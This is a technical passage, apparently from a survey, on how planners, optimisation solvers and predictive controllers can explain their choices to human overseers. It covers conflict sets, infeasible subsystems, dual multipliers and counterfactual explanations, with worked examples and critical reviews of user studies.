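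A set of goals is a conflict set if no plan achieves all of them, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. Conflict sets are smallest in the sense that every goal in them is needed for the conflict, so those in the same problem can differ in size. Visiting all three sites is also impossible, but the three goals don't form a conflict set because no plan can achieve the two that remain after dropping the bridge.

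Fouilhé and colleagues pair conflict sets with *correction sets*. A correction set is a smallest set of goals that the overseer could give up to make the rest achievable. This example has two, {dam} and {tunnel}. Giving up the bridge would free 4 hours but would not solve the problem, although someone who knew only the 15-hour total might well have offered to drop it.

Every correction set must include at least one goal from each conflict. If the budget falls to 9 hours, the bridge also conflicts with the tunnel. The overseer can then give up the tunnel, which is in both conflicts, or give up both the bridge and the dam.

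To explain why a plan omits the dam, the system searches for conflicts made up of the dam and goals that the plan achieves. It finds {dam, tunnel} and reports that visiting the dam would mean giving up the tunnel. If it found no such conflict, the crew could have visited the dam without giving up anything. This would happen if the plan visited only the bridge, so the method can also reveal that a plan is worse than it needs to be.

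### Finding every conflict

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, developed this method for oversubscription planning, in which there are more goals than the resources allow. They contrast it with making the overseer's alternative a requirement and planning again. A conflict holds for every possible plan, whereas a single new plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to her question. For example, if a planner required to include the dam returned a plan with no other site, she might conclude that the dam rules out the bridge too.

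One of their algorithms works down from the full set of goals:

1. Ask a planner whether any plan achieves all the goals within the budget.
2. If not, remove one goal in each possible way and test the sets that remain.
3. Repeat this for every set that turns out to be impossible. An impossible set is a conflict if removing any one of its goals makes it achievable.

For the three sites, the algorithm tests the full set, finds that {dam, tunnel} is the only impossible pair, and then confirms that the crew can visit the dam or the tunnel alone. This takes six tests. Another version starts with no goals and adds them one at a time, which suits problems where only small sets of goals are achievable.

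Each additional goal doubles the number of possible sets of goals, so 19 goals give 524,288. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially. If the crew had 9 hours and 20 sites that each took an hour, every group of ten sites would be a conflict, for a total of 184,756. Real problems often have far fewer conflicts. Many of the standard planning problems the researchers tested had only a handful, although one about a robot carrying balls between rooms had 3,060.

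Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, later avoided a separate planner call for each set of goals. One of their methods explores the reachable states once, records the largest combinations of goals it finds, and skips states that can't lead to a new combination. With a budget of 75 per cent of the best known cost of achieving every goal, it found all the conflicts in 745 of 1,517 test problems, compared with 522 for the earlier algorithms. A system can also compute only the conflicts relevant to one question by making the requested goal compulsory and looking for conflicts among the others.

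In the 2020 method, goals can include preferences about which actions the plan uses, as well as places to visit or parcels to deliver. In one example, a user asks why the plan doesn't avoid a busy road, and the answer is that if it did, a single truck could not deliver all the packages. The later work adds preferences about the order of events.

### Conflict explanations compared with none

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations help people choose between goals. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose which goals a planner should enforce and collect as many points as possible, with a bonus for higher scores. Each of the three tasks had 50 participants who could ask about conflicts and 50 who couldn't.

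| Task | Conflicts | Effect of explanations on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a parent's afternoon | 25 | significantly higher throughout |
| Delivering packages | 37 | significantly higher from 15 minutes onwards |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 102 | no significant difference |

Like the study of the truck's fuel, this one measured what people did with the explanations. But the researchers excluded people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and applied no equivalent test to the other group. They report that 25 per cent of first-time users dropped out. The people left in the explanation group may therefore have been more engaged to begin with, which could account for part of their advantage.

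Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the explanations made no significant difference to scores. Some participants who received no explanations wanted information that conflicts don't provide, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, which is a question about the planning model.

### Asking about conflicts in ordinary language

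Fouilhé and colleagues' 2026 system puts a language model between the user and the conflict explainer. The language model doesn't calculate conflicts, because the researchers consider such models unreliable at complex planning. Four agents, all based on GPT-4.1-mini but with separate histories, handle the conversation:

- The question suggester offers up to three questions that the user can click on.
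- The question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns.
- The goal translator turns a new goal into a logical formula.
- The explanation translator puts the computed answer into words.

In a small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they conflict. The current plan includes the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The question translator turns this into a "how" question about cooking. The explainer computes that the parent would have to give up the match, and the explanation translator turns this result into a reply. Before giving a computed answer, the system also shows users how it interpreted their question, so they can spot a mistranslation.

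The task in their user study was much harder, with 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets among its goals. Participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination of goals. Ten of the 66 people who used the language model found it, compared with nine of the 65 who used a template interface with fixed questions and answers.

The language-model group asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4 compared with 22.8. However, a question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" makes the system check every unmet goal, so the group's questions produced an average of 41.7 calls to the explainer. The language-model interface therefore made information easier to request, but this didn't lead to clearly better plans.

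In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the conversational interface when they use it more, but more motivated participants might have both asked more questions and worked harder on their plans. Users asked 61.7 per cent of the questions by clicking on suggestions, so the study did not mainly test free conversation.

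To look for translation errors, the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions. The system had correctly identified both the question's type and its goals in 91. Most failures were routing errors, in which the system asked for an unnecessary clarification or mistook a new question for a follow-up and so didn't call the explainer. The second error is more serious for an overseer, because the language model then answers without the computation that the new question requires.

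The other translators are largely untested. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone worked on the same problem, and they did not check the explanation translator's summaries. With 224 conflicts to choose from, a summary could omit the one the overseer would have found easiest to resolve.

### The same conflict as inequalities

The inspection problem can also be written for a numerical solver. Let *b*, *d* and *t* stand for the bridge, the dam and the tunnel, each equal to 1 if the crew visits the site and 0 if it doesn't. The overseer's wishes and the time limit become four constraints:

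- Budget: 4*b* + 5*d* + 6*t* ≤ 10
- Bridge: *b* = 1
- Dam: *d* = 1
- Tunnel: *t* = 1

No values satisfy all four constraints. One simple way to find the conflict is to remove each constraint in turn and test the rest. If the problem is still infeasible, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The problem is still infeasible without the bridge constraint, so that one stays out. Removing any of the other three then makes the problem feasible, so they all go back in. The conflict is therefore {budget, dam, tunnel}.

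Specialists call this an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*. It is the numerical counterpart of a conflict set, and Sarwar's method reports the same kind of set for hybrid systems. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) traces the concept to Chinneck and Dravnieks in 1991 and notes that the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi can find such sets. Finding one this way takes one test per constraint, but finding all of them can take exponentially many tests.

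The overseer still gets the same kind of answer: the crew can't visit both the dam and the tunnel within 10 hours. Producing it doesn't require named actions or preconditions, only a solver that can check whether a set of constraints is feasible. Because the conflicting constraints include the time budget, she can see that more time would help. Eleven hours would be enough for the dam and the tunnel, but visiting all three sites would then create a new conflict, and removing it would take a budget of 15 hours.

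Solvers can also suggest repairs by allowing constraints to be broken at a penalty and searching for the smallest change that makes the problem feasible. *OptiRepair* (2026) warns that such a repair can be mathematically valid but useless in practice. In its supply-chain example, relaxing a capacity limit lets one stage order ten times what it can physically handle. An overseer needs to know which constraints are negotiable before she can choose a repair, and the conflict set doesn't contain that information.

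### Unreadable constraints and multiple conflicts

Solvers often include the limits, or bounds, on individual variables in a conflict. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which documents an open-source solver, defines an irreducible infeasible subsystem as a subset of the constraints and these bounds. This can produce strange explanations. In the inspection problem, if the solver treats "*b* is at least 0" as a constraint it may drop, the budget, the dam and the tunnel no longer conflict by themselves, because a negative number of bridge visits would give the crew extra hours.

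There are now two irreducible sets. One contains the budget, the dam, the tunnel and the constraint that the number of bridge visits can't be negative, which would puzzle most overseers. The other contains the budget and all three visits, which wrongly suggests that giving up the bridge would help. Both sets meet the formal definition, but the explanation is only useful if someone has marked bounds like the one on bridge visits as fixed in the solver.

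The SCIP documentation also notes that an infeasible problem can have many such sets and that solvers generally don't guarantee finding the smallest one. SCIP has a faster option that doesn't guarantee irreducibility, so its output may include constraints that play no part in the conflict. Even a correct set may show only one of several conflicts. With a 9-hour budget, an overseer who learns only that the dam and the tunnel conflict might give up the dam, then discover that the bridge and the tunnel conflict too.

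A full list of conflicts can hide a simple pattern. Eifler and colleagues studied a card-game problem in which the player can finish any two of the four suits but never three. Each group of three suits is therefore a conflict, which makes four in total, and an answer that cites only one of them makes those suits seem special. "You can finish only two suits" would be shorter and more informative, but the researchers left detecting such patterns automatically to future work.

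In industrial models, someone also has to translate the constraints into familiar terms. *ORPilot* (2026) gives the example of telling a business user that weekly production capacity conflicts with the minimum demand in week 3. OptiChat, an early chatbot for this purpose, used GPT-4 to explain conflicts found by a solver. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced OptiChat, notes that Greenberg had envisioned a natural-language system like this in 1983.

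Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, add a step between the solver and the language model. Their system attaches a template sentence to each constraint in the conflict and links related constraints in a "graph of reasons", which the language model turns into an explanation. In tests on project schedules and university degree plans, these explanations included more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those the model produced without the graph. Without the solver, a language model may label a feasible alternative impossible.

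### Why the tunnel and not the dam?

The conflict between the dam and the tunnel explains why the crew can't visit both, but not why the planner chose the tunnel. The crew could also have visited the bridge and the dam, which would have taken an hour less. Eifler and colleagues' system shows the user the trade-offs and lets her decide which goals to enforce, because people's preferences are often hard to specify in advance. But an overseer asked to approve a finished plan may want to know why the planner chose it.

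Lera-Leri and colleagues extend conflicts to this kind of question by treating the quality of the solution as another constraint. Suppose the bridge is worth 2 points, the dam 3 and the tunnel 4, so the planner's choice of the bridge and the tunnel is worth 6. The overseer asks why it didn't include the dam. The system adds two constraints:

- Dam: *d* = 1
- Value: 2*b* + 3*d* + 4*t* ≥ 6

No plan can include the dam, earn at least 6 points and stay within the 10-hour budget, though a plan can meet any two of these constraints. The best plan with the dam that fits the budget also visits the bridge and earns 5 points. If all three constraints could be met, some plan with the dam would be at least as good as the planner's, and the planner could not have defended its choice on points alone.

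This answer depends on the points, just as the depot's plan depended on the weight given to emissions. If the dam were worth 5 rather than 3, the bridge and the dam together would be worth 7, more than the planner's choice.

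## Power dispatch and facility siting: explaining solutions of mathematical programs

Electricity grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance, and they sometimes take one action when a cheaper one seems to be available. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) describes these cases, known as "skips", and argues that better explanations would directly benefit people who ask for the reasons. It also finds a shortage of methods for explaining individual solutions to power system problems.

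### Two generators

A town needs 100 units of electricity. Generator A costs 2 euros per unit and can supply up to 60 units. Generator B costs 5 euros per unit and can supply up to 80. If *a* and *b* are the amounts they supply, the problem is:

minimise 2*a* + 5*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 100, 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 60, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 80.

This is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and the variables can take fractional values. The cheapest solution is *a* = 60 and *b* = 40, which costs 320 euros.

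An overseer might ask why B is running when A is cheaper. A has reached its limit, so the remaining 40 units have to come from B. A's limit is an active constraint with a multiplier of 3 euros, because one more unit from A would replace a unit from B and save 5 − 2 = 3 euros. The demand constraint has a multiplier of 5 euros, since B would have to supply any extra unit. B's limit has a multiplier of 0 because B still has 40 units to spare.

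The multipliers also prove that no cheaper plan exists. Because *a* + *b* = 100, the cost of any plan is

2*a* + 5*b* = 5(*a* + *b*) − 3*a* = 500 − 3*a*.

A can supply at most 60 units, so the cost is at least 5 × 100 − 3 × 60 = 320. The 5 and the 3 are the multipliers for demand and for A's limit. An overseer can check this proof without knowing how the solver found the plan. Every linear program that has a best solution also has a proof of this kind, but with thousands of constraints it would be far too long to read.

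The solver has to find values for both outputs that satisfy the constraints together, so neither output comes first and, as with the 100 parcels, there is no chain of causal links. Under the demand equation, if A supplies 60 units, B must supply 40, and vice versa. "B supplies 40 because A supplies only 60" is a better explanation than the reverse only because A is cheaper and has reached its limit.

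### When multipliers mislead

A multiplier is a rate that holds only over a certain range. For A's limit, the rate of 3 euros per unit applies between 20 and 100 units. Expanding A by 60 units would save 120 euros, not the 180 an overseer might expect, because the town needs only 100 units. If A's limit fell below 20, the two generators couldn't meet the demand.

Two limits can also coincide. Suppose the power line from A can carry 60 units, the same amount A can produce. Raising either limit alone saves nothing, because the other still holds A at 60. Raising both by one unit saves 3 euros. The proof above still works, but it can now use A's capacity, the line's capacity, or a mixture of the two, so any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 3 are valid. The solver may report any such pair. If it reports 3 for the generator and 0 for the line, an overseer could pay to enlarge the generator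 and save nothing.

Whole-number decisions raise a further difficulty. An *integer program* requires all its variables to be whole numbers, and a mixed-integer program requires this of only some. Suppose that starting B costs 100 euros. The model then needs a variable *u* that equals 1 if B runs and 0 if it doesn't. The cost increases by 100*u*, and B's limit becomes *b* ≤ 80*u*. The best plan is the same but now costs 420 euros. If *u* is fixed at 1, the multiplier for A's limit is still 3 euros. Raising that limit from 60 to 99 saves 3 euros per unit, but raising it from 99 to 100 saves 103 euros because B no longer has to start. In general, the best cost of an integer program can jump as a limit changes, so no single rate describes how much relaxing the limit saves.

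*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) points out another limitation of sensitivity analysis, the standard study of how changes in the data affect a solution. The analysis aims to find how far the data can change while the optimal solution stays the same, but someone who wanted a different plan needs to know what would change it.

### Changing the data until the foil wins

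Suppose the overseer expected A to supply only 20 units. Solving the problem again with *a* = 20, as the warehouse service would, shows that her plan costs 440 euros, 120 more than the solver's. A counterfactual explanation instead changes the data, such as prices, limits or demand, until the solver would choose her plan without the constraint *a* = 20.

Kurtz and colleagues define three types. Let θ be the changed data, *X*\*(θ) the set of best plans under that data, and *D* the set of plans that match the foil.

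- A *weak* counterfactual makes at least one best plan match the foil: *X*\*(θ) and *D* have a plan in common.
- A *strong* counterfactual makes every best plan match it: *X*\*(θ) lies entirely within *D*.
- A *relative* counterfactual makes some plan in *D* feasible at a cost of no more than α times the original best cost. The asker chooses the factor α.

Here is how they apply to the foil "A supplies 20 units":

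| Type | Change to one price | Best plans after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A's price rises from 2 to 5 euros | any split with A between 20 and 60 |
| Strong | A's price rises above 5 euros | only A at 20 and B at 80 |
| Relative, with α = 1 | B's price falls from 5 to 3.50 euros | only A at 60 and B at 40 |

With the weak counterfactual, the two generators cost the same, so the solver might still return A at 60. The strong counterfactual rules this out, but there is no smallest strong change. A price of 5.01 euros is enough, and so is 5.001, but exactly 5 is not. Weak counterfactuals can have the same problem if the coefficients in the constraints can change. Kurtz and colleagues give the example of minimising *x* subject to *kx* = *k*. If *k* is 0, the best value of *x* is 0, but any positive *k*, however small, forces *x* to be 1.

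In the relative counterfactual, B costs 3.50 euros and the overseer's plan costs 40 + 280 = 320 euros, the same as the original plan does now. The solver would still not choose her plan, because keeping A at 60 would then cost only 260 euros. This counterfactual could help an overseer who has the authority to impose her plan and wants to know when it would fit the current budget, but it would mislead her if she took it to mean that the solver would have chosen her plan.

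Someone approving the plan can also use a weak counterfactual to judge how safe the choice is. If the estimate of A's price could be off by 1 euro, the plan is still the best, because the price would have to rise by 3 euros before another plan was as good.

Someone also has to decide which data can change and how to measure the size of a change. Reducing A's capacity from 60 to 20 would also produce the foil, but there is no natural way to decide whether 40 units of capacity is a smaller change than 3 euros. In their food-basket experiments, Kurtz and colleagues add up the absolute changes, so changing a price by one currency unit counts the same as changing a food's fat content by one gram per 100 grams. Measuring price or fat content in different units could make a different explanation the smallest.

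### A supplier who sells nothing

The United Nations' World Food Programme uses a linear program to choose food baskets that meet nutritional requirements at the lowest cost. A supplier left out of the solution may want to know what she would have to change to be included. Kurtz and colleagues work through a small version with two suppliers, each selling beans, rice and wheat. The best basket is 1,750 grams of wheat from supplier 1, which costs 5,250. Supplier 2 asks for the smallest change to her prices per 100 grams that would let her sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice.

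The weak counterfactual cuts supplier 2's price for beans from 1,434 to 150 and for rice from 1,336 to 75. Any basket of these foods with enough fat also has enough energy and protein, so fat is the only active requirement. Supplier 1's wheat provides fat at 150 per gram, and this is the multiplier that determines the new prices. Supplier 2's beans contain 1 gram of fat per 100 grams and her rice contains half a gram, so at 150 and 75 they provide fat at the same cost as the wheat. When Kurtz and colleagues solved the problem again with these prices, the solution still contained only supplier 1's wheat, so supplier 2 would have sold nothing if she had acted on the explanation and cut her prices by about 90 per cent.

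The relative counterfactual, with α = 1, cuts only the price of her wheat, from 500 to 29.1. At that price, a basket with the beans and rice she wants to sell, plus a large amount of her wheat, would cost no more than the original, but the solver would buy only the wheat.

The researchers found no strong counterfactual within two hours, and changing her prices can't produce one. Since fat is the only requirement that matters, a single food can always supply all of it at the lowest cost. A mixture of beans and rice can tie with that food on cost but can't be the only cheapest plan.

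When supplier 2 could also change the nutritional content of her food, the solver did return a result labelled strong. In that result, her beans are free and provide no energy, and her rice has no fat and sells for about a quarter of its former price. No supplier could act on this. The result is also close to a tie, since her rice would provide energy at almost exactly the same cost as supplier 1's wheat.

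The three types also differ in how long they take to compute. In a larger version with five suppliers who could change only their prices, relative counterfactuals took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and weak ones took 5 to 60 seconds. When nutritional content could change as well, every calculation of a weak counterfactual reached the one-hour limit. The results for strong counterfactuals were so unstable that Kurtz and colleagues did not report them. On a standard collection of linear programs, finding a relative counterfactual took about as long as solving the original problem.

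Relative counterfactuals are easier to compute because the method only has to find a plan that matches the foil at an acceptable cost. For a weak counterfactual, it must also ensure that no other plan costs less, so it searches at once for the new data, the plan and a set of multipliers that proves the plan optimal. The equations then multiply unknown prices by unknown quantities, which makes the problem much harder to solve than a linear program. Relative counterfactuals are the quickest type to compute, but they don't show what the solver would have chosen.

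Kurtz and colleagues recommend using counterfactuals together with "what-if" analysis, the procedure that produced the 440-euro plan, which is generally much easier to compute.

### Why is there no clinic in our district?

Suppose a health service runs a clinic in the city centre and is considering another in the north, which would cost 100 to open. Serving a northern resident costs 3 from the centre and would cost 1 from the new clinic. With 40 northern residents, serving them from the centre costs 120, while the new clinic would cost 100 + 40 = 140, so the best plan is not to open it.

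If the residents ask why the clinic was not opened, what-if analysis shows that opening it would add 20 to the cost. The weak counterfactual is that opening it would be equally good with 50 residents instead of 40. With 51 it would be strictly better, so 51 is the smallest strong counterfactual. A smallest one exists because the number of residents has to be whole. A multiplier would not have helped, because it only shows that each additional resident costs 3 when there are 40, not that the decision changes at 50.

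Real siting problems have many possible sites, each with a limited capacity, and a change in one district can affect which sites open elsewhere. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) uses this kind of problem as its main example. One of its sample explanations is that a facility would have opened if the district's population had been 10 per cent higher.

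Even checking such an answer is hard. For a weak counterfactual, the solver has to find the best plan under the changed data twice, with and without the requirement to open a facility in the district, and confirm that the two costs match. Each is an integer program, which can take a very long time to solve. In a linear program, multipliers can prove that a plan is optimal, so the search for a counterfactual can include that proof among its constraints. Integer programs generally have no such short proof, so the search has to ensure that no competing plan beats the foil, and 50 possible sites give about a quadrillion combinations of open and closed.

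Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, prove that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This places the problem one level above NP-complete ones, such as deciding whether a fact is a demander. The result holds even if every decision is yes or no and only one constraint can change.

### Exact and approximate answers

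The exact method developed by Engelhardt and colleagues avoids listing every competing plan in advance. When only the costs can change, it works as follows:

1. Find the smallest change to the costs that makes a plan matching the foil at least as good as every competitor found so far.
2. Solve the original problem with the changed costs.
3. If this produces a cheaper plan, add it to the list of competitors and return to step 1. Otherwise, the change is an optimal weak counterfactual.

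Changes to a constraint require more work, because they also affect which plans are allowed. For each possible cost of a plan that matches the foil, the method looks for the smallest change that keeps such a plan feasible and rules out every plan with a lower cost.

The researchers tested this on 960 problems with 10 to 40 items, each of which the solver could select or leave out. Data could change by up to 5 per cent. Within ten hours per problem, the method found the smallest counterfactual for 668, classified 250 as having none within the permitted changes, and left 42 unresolved. The researchers also tested 44 larger routing problems, with 45 to 262 locations, limiting changes to a single constraint. They found counterfactuals for 22 of these, in an average of 15 seconds.

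One of their small examples shows that an exact answer can still be unhelpful. The problem amounts to choosing which of ten generators to switch on to supply at least 2,358 units. The cheapest choice is generators 1, 2 and 7, which together supply 2,401. If the owner of generator 4 asks why it is off, the answer is that the smallest change that would switch it on is to reduce the capacity of generator 1 by 41 units and generator 2 by 3. The chosen combination has only 43 units to spare, so losing 44 would leave it short of the demand, and the cheapest remaining combination happens to include generator 4. This doesn't identify anything about generator 4 that its owner could improve. A question limited to changes in her own generator's data would be more useful, though it might have no answer.

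The method works better when the person asking controls the data that change. In a toy traffic problem, a city wants drivers with a limited toll budget to stay out of its centre. The counterfactual is to reduce the toll on one bypass road by one unit, which the city could do.

Goerigk and colleagues give up the guarantee of finding the smallest change to get an answer faster. Their method generates random changes to the data, checks which are valid counterfactuals, and trains a decision tree to separate the valid changes from the others. Each branch tests whether a particular plan would still be feasible under the changed data. The method then looks for the smallest change within the regions the tree classifies as valid, checks it with the solver, and tries to move it closer to the original data.

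They compared this with the earlier exact results on 159 problems. On the 125 where both methods found a counterfactual, the medians were:

| | Exact method | Decision-tree method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 989 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Total change to the data | 36 | 37 |

The approximate answers were therefore only about 3 per cent larger and took a fraction of the time. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the new method could also use fractional changes and the exact method could not. It also leaves out 13 problems where only the exact method found an answer and two where only the new method did.

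The researchers tested facility siting on 100 problems with 50 customers and up to 50 possible sites, letting demands and capacities change by up to 100 per cent. They found no counterfactual for 18 of the problems. No exact method could serve as a benchmark for the other 82, so nobody knows how close those answers are to the smallest change. A district might be told that its population would have to be 10 per cent higher when 4 per cent would have been enough. The method also can't prove that no counterfactual exists, so a failed search is as inconclusive as a timeout in the warehouse.

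The experiments in these three papers measured computing time and the size of the changes, but not whether the answers helped anyone judge a plan. The real cases that Kurtz and colleagues cite to show the need for explanations don't show this either. Employees of Netherlands Railways objected to a new schedule because it was monotonous, then accepted it after the company changed it and explained it better, so the explanation may not have been what persuaded them. In Boston, a plan for school buses would have saved 12 million dollars a year but changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools. The school system dropped it after strong opposition from communities that would have lost out. They objected to the plan's consequences, which a counterfactual would not have changed.

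### Preconditions, effects and goals

Of the three main parts of a symbolic explanation, goals have the closest counterpart in a mathematical program. The requirement to supply 100 units must hold in any acceptable solution, just as a goal must hold at the end of a plan. "B is running because the town needs 100 units and A can supply only 60" is therefore an explanation by goals. Preferences correspond to terms in the objective. Conflicts also carry over, and *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) builds its explanations from the infeasible subsystems that explained the crew's choice of sites.

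Preconditions have a partial counterpart in models with yes-or-no decisions. In Goerigk and colleagues' facility model, a site can supply customers only if it is open, and then only up to its capacity. Being open thus acts as a precondition for serving customers, and a system could reasonably explain that a site is open so that it can serve the north. But the solver handles this constraint like any other inequality, so someone who knows the model has to label it as a precondition. An ordinary limit such as *a* ≤ 60 doesn't act as a precondition, because it restricts how much A supplies regardless of any other decision.

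Effects fit the dispatch model worst. Each unit from A adds one unit to the town's supply, which is a kind of effect, but the contributions merge into a total, so the hospital's electricity can't be traced to either generator the way "parcel at clinic" can be traced to the unloading step in the van plan. The model also has no sequence of states in which a fact could become true and later false. Programs that cover several time periods come closer, because their equations can carry a stored quantity or a temperature from one period to the next. A multiplier can then measure what a small increase in that quantity would be worth at a particular time.

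## A greenhouse controller: explaining actions taken against predicted violations

A greenhouse is at 22 degrees, below its upper limit of 25, when the controller turns on the cooling. A grower who looks at the thermometer sees no reason for this. But the controller has a forecast of strong sunshine, which would heat the greenhouse to 28 degrees three time steps later if the cooling stayed off. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) uses this example to show that the reason for an action can be a predicted future state.

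Controllers of this kind have done well in tests, mostly simulated ones, but few buildings use them routinely. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) lists lack of trust among the barriers, because operators can't interpret or override a controller whose workings they can't see.

### Planning three hours ahead

*Model predictive control* repeats a short cycle:

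1. Measure the current state and get a forecast of outside influences, such as sunshine.
2. Use a model of the system to find the best sequence of inputs over a fixed period ahead, called the *horizon*, without breaking any limits.
3. Apply only the first input.
4. At the next time step, measure again and solve the whole problem again, with the horizon moved forward by one step.

Suppose each step lasts an hour and the sun adds 2 degrees an hour. The cooler can remove at most 1.2 degrees an hour, and each degree costs 3 euros in the first hour and 2 euros after that. The cheapest plan is:

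| Hour | Cooling in the plan | Temperature at the end of the hour | Temperature without any cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 degrees | 23.4 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.2 degrees | 24.2 | 26 |
| 3 | 1.2 degrees | 25.0 | 28 |

The plan schedules as much cooling as possible in the cheaper hours, 2 and 3. The cooler can remove only 2.4 of the 3 degrees in those hours, so it has to remove the other 0.6 now, in hour 1. The temperature limit at the end of hour 3 is active, with a multiplier of 3 euros per degree, because a slightly higher limit would reduce the cooling needed in hour 1. The cooler's capacity limit is also active in hours 2 and 3, with a multiplier of 1 euro per degree in each hour.

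The controller applies the first 0.6 degrees of cooling and then makes a new plan. If clouds arrive within the hour, that plan may contain no cooling. An explanation of the current action therefore depends partly on later actions that the controller may never take.

### Why current readings are not enough

Suppose the greenhouse's sensor readings are identical on two mornings, including a temperature of 22 degrees, but the forecast is sunny for one and cloudy for the other. The controller cools the greenhouse only on the sunny morning, and the readings can't explain the difference.

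Many explanation tools nevertheless rely on readings like these. LIME, one of the best known, varies a model's inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each input affects the output. Naagarajan and colleagues applied it to a greenhouse controller that turned on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME's explanation was that the temperatures inside and outside were low. The explanation from their own method was that without heating the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 degrees by 10:30, below the 18-degree limit.

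LIME could take the forecast into account if someone supplied it as another input, but its explanation would still not include the limit or what would happen without heating.

### From an action to a paragraph

The method considers five kinds of reason in a fixed order and reports the first one it can support: an active safety limit, a lack of feasible alternatives, the prevention of a future violation, a cost saving, or a match with past patterns. It gathers the evidence as follows:

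1. *Find the limit.* The solver returns a multiplier for each hard limit. The method treats a limit as active if its multiplier exceeds a threshold, and selects the one with the largest multiplier relative to its threshold.
2. *Test the limit.* The method removes this limit and solves the problem again. If the first input changes and the new trajectory breaks the limit, the limit counts as a cause of the action. If the trajectory doesn't break it but the cost falls noticeably, the method classifies the action as economic.
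3. *Trace the physical causes.* A graph drawn from the greenhouse equations records, for example, that sunshine raises the temperature and ventilation lowers it. The method follows the arrows back from the limit to find what is pushing the greenhouse towards it.
4. *Look for time lags in past data.* An algorithm called PCMCI searches three months of records for delayed effects. In the greenhouse it found a link between the outdoor temperature and the heating two hours later.
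5. *Write the text.* The language model GPT-4o turns the evidence into a paragraph, but doesn't choose the cause.

The analysis takes less than a second, and the language model accounts for most of the average total of 8.3 seconds. This is fast enough for a controller that acts every 15 minutes. *How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves*, a blog post about earlier work by the same group, says the group doesn't put the grower's question directly to a language model because the model has no information about what is happening inside the optimiser, so nobody could audit its answers.

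The re-solve in step 2 is the strongest evidence, because it changes the controller's own problem and checks whether the action changes too. The time lags in step 4 are much weaker evidence. The controller uses only the measured state and the forecast, so the outdoor temperature two hours ago can affect the heating only through those. A lag may help a grower recognise a pattern, but it isn't a further reason for the controller's decision.

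### Soft limits

Step 1 doesn't work for the limits that matter most in the greenhouse. The controller's plans must keep the temperature within hard limits of 14 and 30 degrees. They may leave the comfort band of 18 to 26 degrees, but the objective then adds a penalty. Because this kind of *soft limit* is a penalty rather than a constraint, it has no multiplier of its own.

For soft limits, the method ranks the penalties by how steeply they rise at the current state. It then removes them one at a time, solving the problem again after each removal, until the resulting trajectory breaks the limit whose penalty was removed. This ranking has the same weakness as LIME. A greenhouse at 22 degrees is well inside the comfort band, so the temperature penalty there should be almost flat. Solving the problem again can still find the right limit, but if removing either of two penalties would lead to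 a violation, the method reports whichever it tries first.

Naagarajan and colleagues work through a longer version of the heating example, now set at 07:45, but the resulting explanation contains several mistakes. It calls 18 degrees the "hard safety limit", although the hard limit in their model is 14. It describes 17.5 degrees as approaching 18, when 17.5 is already below 18. It also presents the forecast outdoor temperature of 5 degrees as 2.57 standard deviations below average, but the analysis had calculated that figure for a reading of 3 degrees two hours earlier.

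The first mistake could change a grower's decision. She should leave the heating on if the plants are in danger, but she might prefer to save the energy if the greenhouse would only drop half a degree below its comfort band. The researchers say that their method sometimes gets the emphasis wrong but never invents constraints, yet in this example the explanation presents a comfort limit as a safety limit.

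### A future limit in place of a goal

"The cooling prevents the greenhouse from exceeding 25 degrees" is close to an explanation by causal links. The cooling lowers the temperature, and the 25-degree limit takes the place of the goal that requires this effect. The forecast sunshine resembles a demander, since the cooling would be unnecessary without it.

But each hour's cooling provides only part of what is needed to stay within the limit. Tracing back from the limit to the last action that satisfied it would credit only the cooling in hour 3, just as the procedure for recovering causal links credited only the robot's second charging stop. Solving the problem again without the first 0.6 degrees of cooling avoids this mistake, because it shows that the greenhouse would reach 25.6 degrees even with the cooler at full power for the next two hours.

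The predicted violation also doesn't fully explain why the cooling starts *now*, because the cooler's limited capacity is part of the reason. With a cooler twice as powerful, the forecast without cooling would still be 28 degrees, but the cheapest plan would wait until hour 2. Raising either the temperature limit or the cooler's capacity would postpone the cooling, but a method that reports only the limit with the largest multiplier would leave out the capacity.

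A test of timing has to remove only the first hour's cooling and let the controller replan the remaining hours. If the cooling stays off for all three hours, the temperature reaches 28 degrees with either cooler, which would wrongly suggest that the powerful cooler also had to start at once. In the heating example, the researchers compare the plan with a forecast without heating. This shows that the greenhouse needed heat that morning, but not that the heating had to start at 07:45.

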